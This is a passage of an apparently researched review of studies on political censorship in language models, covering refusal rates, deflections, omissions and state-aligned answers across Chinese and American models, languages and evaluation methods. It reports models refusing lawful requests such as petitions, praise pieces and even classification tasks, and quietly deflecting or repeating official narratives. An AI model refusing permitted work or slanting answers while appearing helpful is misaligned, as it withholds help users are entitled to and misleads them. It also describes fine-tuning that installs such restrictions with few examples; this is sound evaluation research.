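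Some of the effect might come from a tendency to refuse requests about organising of any kind. Organising raised refusals by about 8 points on the non-political requests, which leaves roughly 19 points that seem specific to politics. This remainder is uncertain because there were only 12 non-political requests. It is statistically significant when generalising to new topics (p = 0.037) but not to new models (p = 0.26).

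The four Chinese models differ sharply, which is a good reason for caution about new ones. When the user wanted to organise people, refusals rose by 49 points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen and 19 for Kimi, but barely changed for DeepSeek (−2). DeepSeek refused nine tenths of the requests set in China whether or not the user wanted to organise anyone. The average of 27.1 points therefore describes no single model well, and researchers working with DeepSeek can't assume it applies.

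The 41.7 per cent refusal rate for solitary criticism is higher than research on social media would predict. To test whether the models mistake criticism for a call to action, Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models, in Chinese, to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95.2 per cent of the solitary criticism as non-mobilising. Yet in the English experiment, these three models had refused about a fifth of the requests they labelled this way.

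Doubao refused even to classify 61 of the 72 prompts about organising people politically in China, but it did not refuse to classify any of the prompts about the library book drive and similar activities. Classifying a request doesn't help anyone carry it out, so these refusals are especially hard to justify on safety grounds.

### The comparison between countries that failed

Liu and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach, which is to compare Chinese models with American ones. They matched 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as rigging elections and planning coups, with 58 non-political harmful requests of similar severity. If Chinese models are specially restrictive about politics, the gap between the two groups of models should be wider on the political requests:

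(88.8 − 64.7) − (100 − 94.3) = 18.4 points

The Chinese models refused 88.8 per cent of the political requests and the American models 64.7 per cent. On the non-political requests the rates were 100 and 94.3 per cent. The result is in the expected direction, but it is based on only eight models. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and 17 of them give a difference at least as large. A result this big would therefore turn up about a quarter of the time even if the labels "Chinese" and "American" had nothing to do with refusal (p = 0.243).

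Two American models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-4o, account for almost all of the 18.4-point difference. Gemini refused 20.7 per cent of the political requests and GPT-4o refused 60.3 per cent. The other two American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, refused 89.7 and 87.9 per cent, so their average equals that of the Chinese models. Without Gemini and GPT-4o, the difference is −0.9 points.

A ceiling distorts the calculation as well. The Chinese models refused every non-political request, so they had no room to show any more caution there. If they were more cautious about everything, the extra caution could appear only in the political half, where it would look like political sensitivity. (Refusing a request as first written is also a weak sign of good safety training, since many of the Chinese models' refusals gave way when Liu and colleagues reworded the request.)

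Even a clear result would have been weak evidence about political refusal, because refusing to help plan a coup is a safety refusal regardless of where the model was built. The matched requests about petitions and opinion pieces avoid this problem because they involve lawful, peaceful activity. They also don't depend on which American models a researcher chooses for comparison.

### American models that refuse when China is named

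The same experiment also provides the best evidence that such refusals are not peculiar to Chinese models. The American models refused none of the requests set abroad and 22.9 per cent of those set in China. Nearly all of these refusals concerned organising people. The published regression implies that the American models refused about two thirds of the requests to organise opposition in China and about a quarter of the requests to organise support.

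Risk to the user could explain much of this. Someone who organises a strike in Wuhan may go to prison, even if the prompt describes the strike as lawful. A model that declines for this reason is making a safety refusal. A researcher would call it political if they saw only that the refusal disappeared when the city was changed to Lyon.

Requests to write something alone separate the two groups of models more cleanly. Across all settings, the American models refused 0.5 per cent of these requests and the Chinese models refused 32.6 per cent. Publishing criticism in China can be dangerous too, but publishing praise for the government's pension plan is not, and the Chinese models refused 23.6 per cent of the requests to write something alone in support of the government. Such requests are a better measure of political refusal than requests about protests.

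The Oversight Board found that American models apply other countries' speech restrictions too. It compared five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that don't (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States). The researchers sent all the requests in English from Australia, where such criticism is legal, and switched off the hosting companies' additional content filters. On average, the ten models tested refused 34 per cent of requests for critical flyers and limericks about the first group and 14 per cent of those about the second.

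| Model | Places that permit criticism | Places that punish it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% refused | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

On this task, DeepSeek's models behave much like Gemini 3 Pro and Llama, so the pattern isn't confined to Chinese models. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write all five flyers against the king of Cambodia and three of the five against Xi, and it often mentioned laws against insulting the monarch. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five against Xi. Llama is therefore not a neutral Western comparison for Chinese models on requests like these, though researchers often use it as one.

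The models differed more clearly when the Board asked for opinions. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an answer favourable to China's leaders or institutions in all 60 cases where it answered, and R1 did so in 84 per cent of 56 cases. Grok 4 Fast did so in 2 per cent. A study that counted only refusals to write flyers would have missed this difference.

Taiwan complicates the explanation based on danger to the user. It has strong protections for speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 per cent of requests for critical material about Taiwan, against 7.5 per cent for the other four permissive places. The Board's table of Taiwan results seems to attach some figures to the wrong models. In the table, for example, Gemini 3 Flash has a refusal rate of 25 per cent, but according to the text it refused nothing. The figures match the text if that row belongs to DeepSeek-V3.2. The Claude figures already match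 the text.

Training data may partly explain these refusals. *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (Osmonbekov, 2026) discusses the Board's results alongside a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state media in a public training dataset. When the *Nature* researchers trained Llama 2 further on 6,400 state-scripted news items, it gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original model did nearly 80 per cent of the time. The experiment didn't test whether the same material makes a model refuse, and the Board could not determine the cause of the refusals it found.

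The wording of a question may help separate political caution from ordinary caution. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Greg Frank tested models with questions on the same topics at four levels, from neutral to provocative. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only at the two most provocative levels, for example when a prompt called Xi an authoritarian dictator. The Chinese models that refused tended to do so even when simply asked what happened at Tiananmen Square. This check is incomplete, because some Chinese models answered every English question at every level.

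### From eight prompts to thirty-two

A study that uses matched pairs can still have too few prompts. Frank also screened 46 models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. He paired questions about China with similar questions about other places: Tiananmen with the Kent State shootings, Xinjiang with the wartime internment of Japanese Americans, and Tibet with Western Sahara. These pairs are less closely matched than Liu and colleagues', since the paired events differ in scale and fame as well as in country.

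A first run with eight prompts of each kind seemed to show large effects in many models, including some from outside China. Most of these effects disappeared with 32 prompts of each kind.

| Model | Extra refusals on China, 8 prompts | Extra refusals on China, 32 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | +88 points | +9 |
| DeepSeek v3-0324 | +75 | −3 |
| MiniMax | +61 | 0 |
| Baidu ERNIE | −50 | +74 |

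With eight prompts, one changed answer moves the result by 12.5 points. The uncertainty in a difference between two refusal rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, each measured on *n* prompts, is roughly

SE = √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ]

If a model refuses about half of the prompts in each set, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between the two refusal rates is about 49 percentage points either way with eight prompts per set. Quadrupling that to 32 prompts per set only halves the margin, to about 25 points.

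Frank attributes the collapse to noise, but chance in the choice of prompts probably doesn't fully explain it. A difference of 88 points on eight pairs means a net seven extra refusals. If the later 32 pairs included those eight, the eight alone would have contributed 22 points, but Kimi-K2 scored only 9. Something else may have changed between the runs, such as the company hosting the model or the number of failed calls.

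Of the 38 models with usable results, four refused questions about China at least 20 points more often than the parallel questions: ERNIE and Qwen3-8B (both +74), Amazon's Nova (+38) and a model from the Chinese company Meituan (+21). Four more had gaps of between 10 and 20 points, or only three to six prompts. The 29 models with gaps within ten points of zero included recent GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models, and several Chinese ones. Nova's result shows that an American model can also have a large gap, but the cause can't be determined from this screen.

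Frank found almost no gap for Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek v3-0324, but Liu and colleagues found gaps of 74 and 79 points for later models from the same two companies. Differences in version and host may explain some of this. The requests also differed, since Frank asked mostly about events and leaders, while Liu and colleagues asked for help with political activity. A model that will discuss Tiananmen, perhaps in approved terms, may still refuse to help with a petition in Chengdu, so a rate measured on one kind of request can't be used to estimate the rate for the other.

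## Refusals, deflections and official answers

A refusal rate measures only one of the ways a model can withhold information. The table shows five possible answers to the question "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?"

| Output | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Declines, and makes it plain that it is declining | It "will not provide any false or potentially illegal information" and suggests a more positive subject |
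| Deflection | Withholds the help without saying so, by changing the subject, hedging or pointing to official channels | It describes the size of the square and recommends official publications |
| Omission | Writes about the subject but leaves out the central facts | It describes lanterns and dumpling stalls at the 1989 New Year celebrations and never mentions the protests |
| State-aligned answer | Repeats the official position as fact, or leaves out well-documented facts against it | It calls the protests a minor disturbance that ended peacefully and blames Western misinformation for other accounts |
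| Factual answer | Gives the main documented facts | It gives a timeline from the first student gatherings in April to the shootings in June, with several estimates of the dead |

The refusal is a real answer from Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. García-Ferrero and colleagues printed it beside the factual answer, which the same model gave after they altered its activations. The omission and the state-aligned answer come from instructions the researchers wrote for a second model that classified answers. The deflection is a made-up example.

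These categories overlap. The New Year answer is also state-aligned, because it leaves out facts that count against the government. A factual answer can still contain mistakes. The altered model's timeline lists the activist Chen Ziming among the casualties, but he survived, went to prison and died in 2014.

For a user who wants help with a task, a deflection is no more useful than a refusal. When Liu and colleagues repeated their matched political requests in Chinese, 23 per cent of the Chinese models' answers were deflections, compared with 2 per cent in English. Counting only refusals therefore made the models look more helpful in Chinese than they were. Counting deflections as well widened the gap between requests set in China and requests set abroad.

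Omission is harder to measure, because someone has to decide what a complete answer would contain. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) used agreement among models as the standard. They collected 14 models' descriptions of 2,371 political figures and had another model record what each description praised the person for or accused them of. If at least 80 per cent of the models mentioned an accusation of war crimes, for example, the researchers counted its absence from any other model's description as an omission.

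Baidu's model seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but omitted a lot about them. The evidence for this is weak, because the models reached a consensus about crimes for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China. Baidu's model also wrote shorter answers than most, which left less room for any particular fact.

This method counts omissions only when a model agrees to discuss a person, so the refusal rate affects the omission rate. If a developer replaced refusals with vague answers, the refusal rate would fall and the omission rate would rise, but users would learn nothing more.

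### Four generations of Qwen

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank gave several Qwen models 16 accusatory or provocative prompts in Chinese. He counted refusals and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the other answers for "steering", from 1 (neutral and informative) to 5 (Party talking points that deny established facts). In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on Qwen models that accept images as well as text. They collected 2,412 answers from each model generation, half of them in Chinese, and had Claude Opus 4.7 judge refusal and state-aligned framing separately.

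| Generation | Refusals, Frank | Steering score, Frank | Refusals, Yang and colleagues | State-aligned framing, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | not tested | not tested | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.2% (1 of 16) | 4.33 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3 | 25% (4 of 16) | 4.83 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0% | 5.00 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Both Qwen3.5 models that Frank tested, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, got the highest possible steering score. A researcher who looked only at Frank's refusal data might still conclude that Qwen3.5 has no political restrictions.

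The refusals are too few to establish a trend. Frank describes a fall from 25 per cent to zero across three generations, but the earliest of the three refused only once. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B differed on four prompts, and if they were equally likely to refuse, all four differences would still point the same way about one time in eight. Gemini also tagged two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers, both short scripts, as similar to refusals. Counting them would raise the model's refusal rate to 12.5 per cent.

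The steering score started at 4.33, so it had little room to rise, and nobody checked the 5.00 against human judgement. But Gemini did give low scores to some answers about China. GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, averaged 1.08 on the same prompts, and every model scored about 1 on parallel questions about Western events.

In Yang and colleagues' larger test, refusals also declined unevenly, with the newest model refusing more often than its predecessor. State-aligned framing rose with every generation, although four generations are too few for a statistically significant trend (p = 0.083). The models also differed in size, and Qwen3.5 had a different architecture from the earlier models.

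Longer answers may explain part of the rise. The median answer grew from 203 characters in Qwen2 to 806 in Qwen3.5. The judge had instructions to flag any answer that promoted the official narrative, even if it also contained accurate facts, so longer answers had more text that could trigger a flag.

Qwen3.5-9B received the maximum steering score in one study, but only a third of its answers in the other used state-aligned framing. The prompts probably explain much of this difference. Most of Yang and colleagues' prompts asked for a neutral description of a picture, which is less likely than a hostile question to lead a model to take a position. Across all nine models in their study, state-aligned framing appeared in 9.8 per cent of answers when the prompt showed a subject in a picture and in 36.5 per cent when it named the same subject in words.

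### Human coding of four models

Frank also had people classify Chinese-language answers from four small models, 32 answers from each. An answer could belong to several categories, so the rows add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B distilled version) | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
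| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

GLM-4-9B was the only model that refused anything, so ranking the models by refusals would make it look the most censored, even though it was the most accurate by a wide margin. Evasive answers don't prove censorship either. Phi-4-mini, a small American model, gave many of them, but it may know little about Chinese political history.

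Each row is based on only 16 different prompts, fewer than the number of answers suggests. Judging by the published totals, half of the answers came from control runs, in which Frank removed an unrelated direction from the model's activations and found no effect. With 16 prompts, the 95 per cent interval is about 72 to 99 per cent for Qwen's propaganda rate and 64 to 97 per cent for GLM's accuracy. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference between these two models, but the exact rates are uncertain and apply only to hostile questions.

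### What DeepSeek-R1 dropped from its answers

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared R1's reasoning with its final answers, using DeepSeek's API in February and March 2025. They asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each of 646 topics from China Digital Times' archive of censored articles. They added 20 topics unrelated to Chinese politics as controls.

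Twelve of the 646 topics produced no answer at all. Four returned an API error and eight a blank reply, which could have come from a filter around the model. For the rest, Qiu and colleagues counted how many words from the topic appeared in the reasoning and in the answer:

relevance = 100 × (topic words in the answer) / (topic words in the reasoning)

The score was zero for 72 topics, about 11 per cent, meaning that R1 reasoned about the topic but then wrote an answer containing none of its words. No control scored zero. Most of the 72 topics involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action.

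A search for the blank reasoning that Naseh and colleagues found would have missed all 72 of these cases. The relevance score can also miss state-aligned answers, which score well if they name the topic.

To see what R1 dropped from its other answers, Qiu and colleagues gave its reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's output as the expected answer. On topics about particular events, R1 omitted "transparency" in 52 cases where the expected answer included it, and "fact" in 58. R1 used "oversight" less often than V3 on 18 topics and more often on 5. On broader social issues, R1 used "innovation" more often than V3 on 49 topics and less often on 17. The researchers associate this word with official propaganda because it is common in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper.

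These word counts are weaker evidence than the 72 changes of subject. R1 writes its reasoning and answer as one continuous text, while the expected answers came from V3, which has its own style. The words most often missing from R1's answers included "dimension" and "objective", which look more like V3's way of organising an essay than words a censor would remove. Qiu and colleagues don't give the same word lists for the control topics, which would have shown how much of the difference was style. V3 also censors some subjects, so the comparison can't reveal facts that both models leave out.

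### Phrase lists, AI judges and human coders

The simplest way to score answers is to search them for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI assistant". García-Ferrero and colleagues found that this didn't work for their Qwen models. Yang and colleagues found that a list of refusal phrases caught 73 per cent of open refusals but only 4.6 per cent of state-aligned answers. Three automatic checks on wording and length, used together, still missed 83.5 per cent of the state-aligned answers.

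Phrase matching misses state-aligned answers because they usually read like ordinary ones. An answer that describes a detention camp in Xinjiang as a "vocational skills education and training center" contains no apology or mention of the model's guidelines. About three quarters of the state-aligned answers in Yang and colleagues' study contained a harmless-sounding substitution like this.

A language model used as a judge can classify answers by meaning, but its results depend on its instructions. García-Ferrero and colleagues gave their judge descriptions of twelve kinds of evasion, including moral lecturing, feigned ignorance and official narratives, and asked for a single verdict of "refusal" or "not refusal". Qwen3-Next-80B refused 92.35 per cent of 340 sensitive prompts about Chinese politics. This figure counts propaganda as refusal and would count garbled text too, so it isn't comparable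 with Frank's 25 per cent for Qwen3-8B. It probably also includes some safety refusals. The researchers considered a refusal rate of 30 to 40 per cent reasonable for this set because some of the prompts could incite insurrection.

The judge in *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of methods for detecting deception, labels each response as truthful, deceptive or a refusal. It sees the final answer but not the reasoning, and the researchers discard the refusals. This scheme separates propaganda from truthful answers. But if a model refuses the most sensitive questions, the remaining answers will make it look more truthful than if it had answered them all.

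AI judges are good at deciding whether a model helped. Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In Liu and colleagues' study, agreement on refusal was higher between the AI reviewers and human coders (kappa = 0.94) than between the two human coders (kappa = 0.89).

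AI judges are much less reliable on political slant. Frank compared them with a human coder on 96 answers, two thirds of them from models whose activations he had altered. The human coder classed 16 per cent of the answers as politically evasive, while Claude Haiku 4.5 classed 32 per cent that way and Gemini 45 per cent. The human coder agreed on only 14 of the 43 answers that Gemini classed as evasive, and classed about half of the others as partly factual. Gemini also produced the steering scores for the Qwen generations, so those scores may be too high.

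Yang and colleagues found the opposite error when they compared two AI judges with the majority view of three human experts on 200 answers. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 44 per cent of the answers that the experts considered state-aligned, and the experts agreed with 86 per cent of its flags. The experts therefore found about twice as many state-aligned answers as Opus did (0.86 / 0.44 ≈ 2). The ratio was about the same for GPT-5.5.

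The studies' different labels may explain some of this disagreement. Frank's judges had to pick one of eight categories, and an incomplete answer could count as either evasive or partly factual. Yang and colleagues' judges decided only whether an answer advanced the official narrative. Neither study provides a correction factor for other researchers' results.

Human coding isn't always reliable either. Frank's two coders agreed closely about evasion in the 96 answers (κ = 0.93), but much less about evasion in the Chinese-language answers from the four small models (κ = 0.40).

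Opus found state-aligned framing 3.2 times as common in the Chinese models as in the others, while GPT-5.5 found it only 1.6 times as common in the same answers. At least one of the judges must therefore make errors at different rates for the two groups. That can distort comparisons between models, which would still hold if a judge missed the same share of state-aligned answers from every model.

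These scoring errors carry over into any dataset built from the labels. Suppose a model openly refuses 10 of 100 political questions, gives state-aligned answers to 60 and factual answers to 30. If a phrase list was as accurate as the one Yang and colleagues tested and never flagged a factual answer, it would label about 10 responses "refused" and 90 "answered". About 57 of those 90 would be state-aligned, and 3 would be refusals the list missed. A researcher who computed a refusal direction from these labels would mostly be comparing refusals with state-aligned answers.

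García-Ferrero and colleagues counted state-aligned answers as refusals, which takes them out of the compliant group but mixes them with open refusals. Yang and colleagues labeled refusal and slant separately, which lets a researcher study either one.

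## Answers that change with the language of the question

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, GLM-Z1-9B, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 English questions about Chinese politics, including hostile ones about Tiananmen. When asked in Chinese, the same model refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Ignorance can't fully explain these refusals, because the model gave accurate answers in English.

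### How one set of weights can give two answers

One possible cause is that a model learns to write about politics in Chinese mostly from Chinese documents, and censorship has removed much of the criticism from these and left the official wording. Another is the choice of refusal examples in post-training. If a developer writes most of its political refusals in Chinese, the model may learn to refuse reliably in Chinese but less reliably in other languages.

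The model may also have learned a rule tied to language, such as "withhold the answer if the topic is sensitive and the question is in Chinese". A developer could teach this deliberately by training the model to refuse sensitive questions in Chinese and answer the same questions in English. The model could also learn it by accident if its English training data contained normal answers to such questions.

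A higher refusal rate in Chinese doesn't tell these causes apart. Suppose a researcher asks sensitive and ordinary questions in both languages and fits

refusal = *a* + *b* · sensitive + *c* · Chinese + *d* · (sensitive × Chinese)

Here *c* is a general tendency to refuse more in Chinese, whatever the subject, and *d* is the extra refusal that appears only when a sensitive question is in Chinese. A positive *d* means the model isn't just more cautious or less capable in Chinese. But any of the three causes can produce a positive *d*, so telling them apart takes a training experiment or another kind of evidence.

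*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), the best such experiment, found that 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in a public training dataset shared long passages with state-coordinated media. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the name.

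They then continued pretraining Llama 2, whose training data had contained little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on similar events, or a random sample of Chinese web text. All three made the model's answers more favourable to Beijing, and the scripted news had the largest effect. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democracy.

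The scripted news had its strongest effect in Chinese. The effect spread to Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some written characters and therefore some tokens with Chinese. It also reached English. The post-training was ordinary and entirely in English, so the model had not been given any Chinese refusal examples or any rule about Chinese. Training text alone can therefore make a model's political slant, though not necessarily its refusals, depend on the language.

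The closest evidence on refusal examples comes from a small fine-tuning experiment by Naseh and colleagues. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and began to censor other Chinese topics too. When they used only ten censored examples, all with the same stock apology, the model censored its answers to 98.5 per cent of the Taiwan questions.

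A few dozen examples are therefore enough to install a restriction, and a developer wouldn't need many in any one language. But the training examples and test questions were all in English. Training on Chinese examples and testing in English would show how far such a restriction spreads between languages.

### Models that are stricter in Chinese

Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, shows one of the largest differences between languages. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, asked it questions in four languages and counted how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agreed with. In Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points, compared with 7 per cent in English and minimal rates in Spanish and Arabic (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, 2025).

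CAISI found a similar rate in Chinese for R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, and called it the most censored Chinese model it had tested. It also tested Qwen3-Next-80B in the same four languages, but published those scores only as a chart. CAISI's earlier report on DeepSeek used 190 questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, and found censorship in both English and Chinese. CAISI expanded the question set before testing Kimi, so the scores in the two reports aren't comparable.

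The 26 per cent is an average over questions, so a model could reach it by agreeing with about a quarter of the talking points in every answer, or with all of them in a quarter of its answers and none in the rest. A researcher choosing prompts for an experiment would need to know which pattern produced the figure.

Frank's results for smaller models mostly point the same way:

| Model | Refused in English, of 32 | Refused in Chinese, of 16 | Steering score in Chinese (1 to 5) |
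|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-9B | 0 | 3 or 4 | 3.75 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0 | 3 | 1.08 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 0 | 3 or 4 | 1.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B distilled version) | 0 | 2 | 3.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 1 | 4.33 |

For GLM-Z1 and Phi-4, one of Frank's tables implies three refusals on the Chinese-language questions and another gives four. The two sets of questions differ in sharpness as well as language, since the English set includes neutral wordings and the Chinese set has only the two sharpest of Frank's four levels.

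This matters most for Qwen3-8B, whose refusal rate seems to double from 12.5 per cent in English to 25 per cent in Chinese. If its four English refusals were all on sharply worded questions, its rate on comparable questions was 25 per cent in both languages. The English figure is also doubtful, because it is hard to reconcile with the 74-point gap Frank found for the model on English questions through OpenRouter.

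The problem of wording does not apply to GLM-Z1, because it answered every English question, including the sharpest. But only three or four of its answers became refusals in Chinese. If language made no difference, that many changes would all go in the same direction between one time in eight and one time in four. Its steering score of 3.75 adds some support, since it means many of its other Chinese answers leaned towards the official position.

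Like GLM-Z1, Phi-4 went from no refusals in English to three or four in Chinese, although Microsoft has no evident reason to train it to follow Chinese political restrictions. Its low steering score shows that it rarely gave the official line when it did answer. Frank asked his comparison questions about Western events only in English, so his data can't show whether Phi-4 refuses more in Chinese on every subject. In terms of the equation, he measured *c* and *d* together.

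Phi-4's result also weakens the idea that neutral wordings can separate political caution from ordinary caution. Phi-4 refused only provocative questions, but this may be entirely because it refused nothing in English and the Chinese set contained no neutral wordings.

### Results that don't fit the pattern

Naseh and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 had censored in English. R1 censored 99.57 per cent of them in Chinese, 81.34 per cent in Korean and 61.16 per cent in Farsi. Because the set excludes prompts that R1 didn't censor in English, the data can't show whether R1 is stricter in English or in Chinese.

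The three translated sets can fairly be compared with one another, since the researchers didn't select prompts by their results in any of those languages. The drop from Chinese to Farsi is much too large to be due to chance. Some of it may come from the translation, because nine tenths of the prompts were social media posts, and a post that loses its slang or sarcasm may no longer look like a sensitive question.

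The form of the censorship also changed. Open refusals fell from about 270 in English to about two in Chinese, where nearly all the censored answers were template-like and favourable to China.

The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested also gave fewer open refusals in Chinese than in English, and deflected more. Setting a request in China added about 62 points to the refusal rate in English but only about 20 in Chinese. Counting deflections as refusals closed only part of the gap between the languages. The effect of asking for help organising people was nearly the same in both, at 27.1 points in English and 29.2 in Chinese.

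The country mattered less in Chinese, possibly because a request written in Chinese already suggests a user in China, even if it names Lisbon instead of Zhengzhou. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also used hosted services, whose keyword filters may treat Chinese and English text differently, and their Chinese results rest on preliminary classification by two AI reviewers.

Tests of Chinese companies' own chatbots have found little difference between languages. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders put more than 100 prompts to three of these chatbots and got almost the same results in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. In *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, Lin and Sadeghi (2025) found that five chatbots repeated false claims about Taiwan in both English and Mandarin. These results may not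 hold for models run from downloaded weights.

### Ten questions about Taiwan

One benchmark seems to show Chinese models doing worse in English. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026), by a member of Taiwan's parliament, tested 17 models through OpenRouter on ten questions about Taiwan, including "Is Taiwan a country?" and "Who governs Taiwan?" To pass a question, a model had to acknowledge the island's self-government and avoid a list of Beijing's phrases, such as "inalienable part". Under these rules, some answers that only reported both sides' positions would fail.

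| Model | Passed in Chinese, of 10 | Passed in English, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
| MiniMax M2 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 |

The scores don't support Ko's suggestion that Chinese developers may have tuned their models to spread propaganda to English speakers. Qwen2.5 and Kimi each differ between the two languages by only one question, MiniMax differs in the opposite direction, and two models got the worst possible score in both languages. Ko also says that 15 of the 17 models treated the languages differently, but the published scores show a difference for only 12.

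Only DeepSeek Chat had a sizeable gap. It passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English, and none the other way round. Ko calls this statistically significant (p = 0.046), but uses an approximation that is unreliable for such small numbers. An exact calculation gives p = 2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125.

The Chinese questions were also in traditional characters, which people use in Taiwan and Hong Kong but not generally in mainland China. This script may lead a model to draw more on Taiwanese writing or respond as if the user were Taiwanese. Either effect would explain the better scores in Chinese without assuming any plan to influence English speakers. Ko acknowledges that questions in simplified characters might produce more pro-Beijing answers.

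### Which causes the evidence supports

Training text is the most convincing explanation for differences in slant, because the same differences appear in models not trained by Chinese companies. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese and English, translated each pair of answers into a single language, and had research assistants pick the one more favourable to Beijing. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese question 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time, as expected by chance, on questions unrelated to China. With an AI judge, the figure for questions about China was 84.0 per cent for answers from GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for answers from Claude Opus.

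The effect also appears in languages other than Chinese. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, GPT and Claude models described governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free. DeepSeek may show a similar effect in Russian. StopFake, a fact-checking site, describes an audit in which DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers about the war in Ukraine were largely accurate, while several of its Russian answers endorsed the Kremlin's position. The audit had only seven questions, but Chinese refusal examples would be unlikely to cause such a pattern.

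R1's censorship looks more like the product of post-training. If it came mainly from Chinese text, it should spread most easily to languages that share tokens with Chinese, and so be stricter in Korean than in English. But in English, R1 censored at least 88 per cent of the balanced set of questions, which Naseh and colleagues had chosen without regard to its answers. It censored only 81 per cent of the Korean prompts, all translations of prompts it had censored in English. This comparison is rough because the two sets contain different questions, but it suggests that DeepSeek trained the restriction in both English and Chinese, and that it weakened as it spread to languages with fewer examples. Naseh and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

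There is no comparable evidence for a learned rule about language. Frank interprets GLM-Z1's behaviour as Chinese input activating a different policy, but a model that had seen refusal examples only in Chinese would behave the same way. A useful test would be to ask a question in Chinese and request the answer in English, then do the reverse. A rule triggered by the language of the question should still apply when the answer is in the other language, while the effect of a habit of writing official Chinese prose should weaken. The test wouldn't show whether anyone intended the rule.

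### Language compared with developer

Pan and Xu asked their questions about Chinese politics in both English and Chinese. Every model refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. They conclude that Chinese training text can't by itself explain why Chinese models refuse more.

That is reasonable for refusals, but a small difference between languages could partly mean that the influence of Chinese text has spread to the English answers. Chinese developers may use more of this text than American ones do, and Waight and colleagues found that it also affects a model's answers in English. Pan and Xu also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which misses the deflections that Liu and colleagues found to be common in Chinese.

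Some of the translated questions aren't equivalent. In Pan and Xu's full list, one Chinese question asks about the "three years of difficulty", the official name for the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, while the English version asks about the "Great Chinese Famine". Another pair has the "June Fourth incident" in Chinese and the "1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre" in English. The blunter wording might raise refusals in English and hide part of the language effect. But a developer's refusal examples may most often use the usual Chinese name for an event, which would exaggerate the effect.

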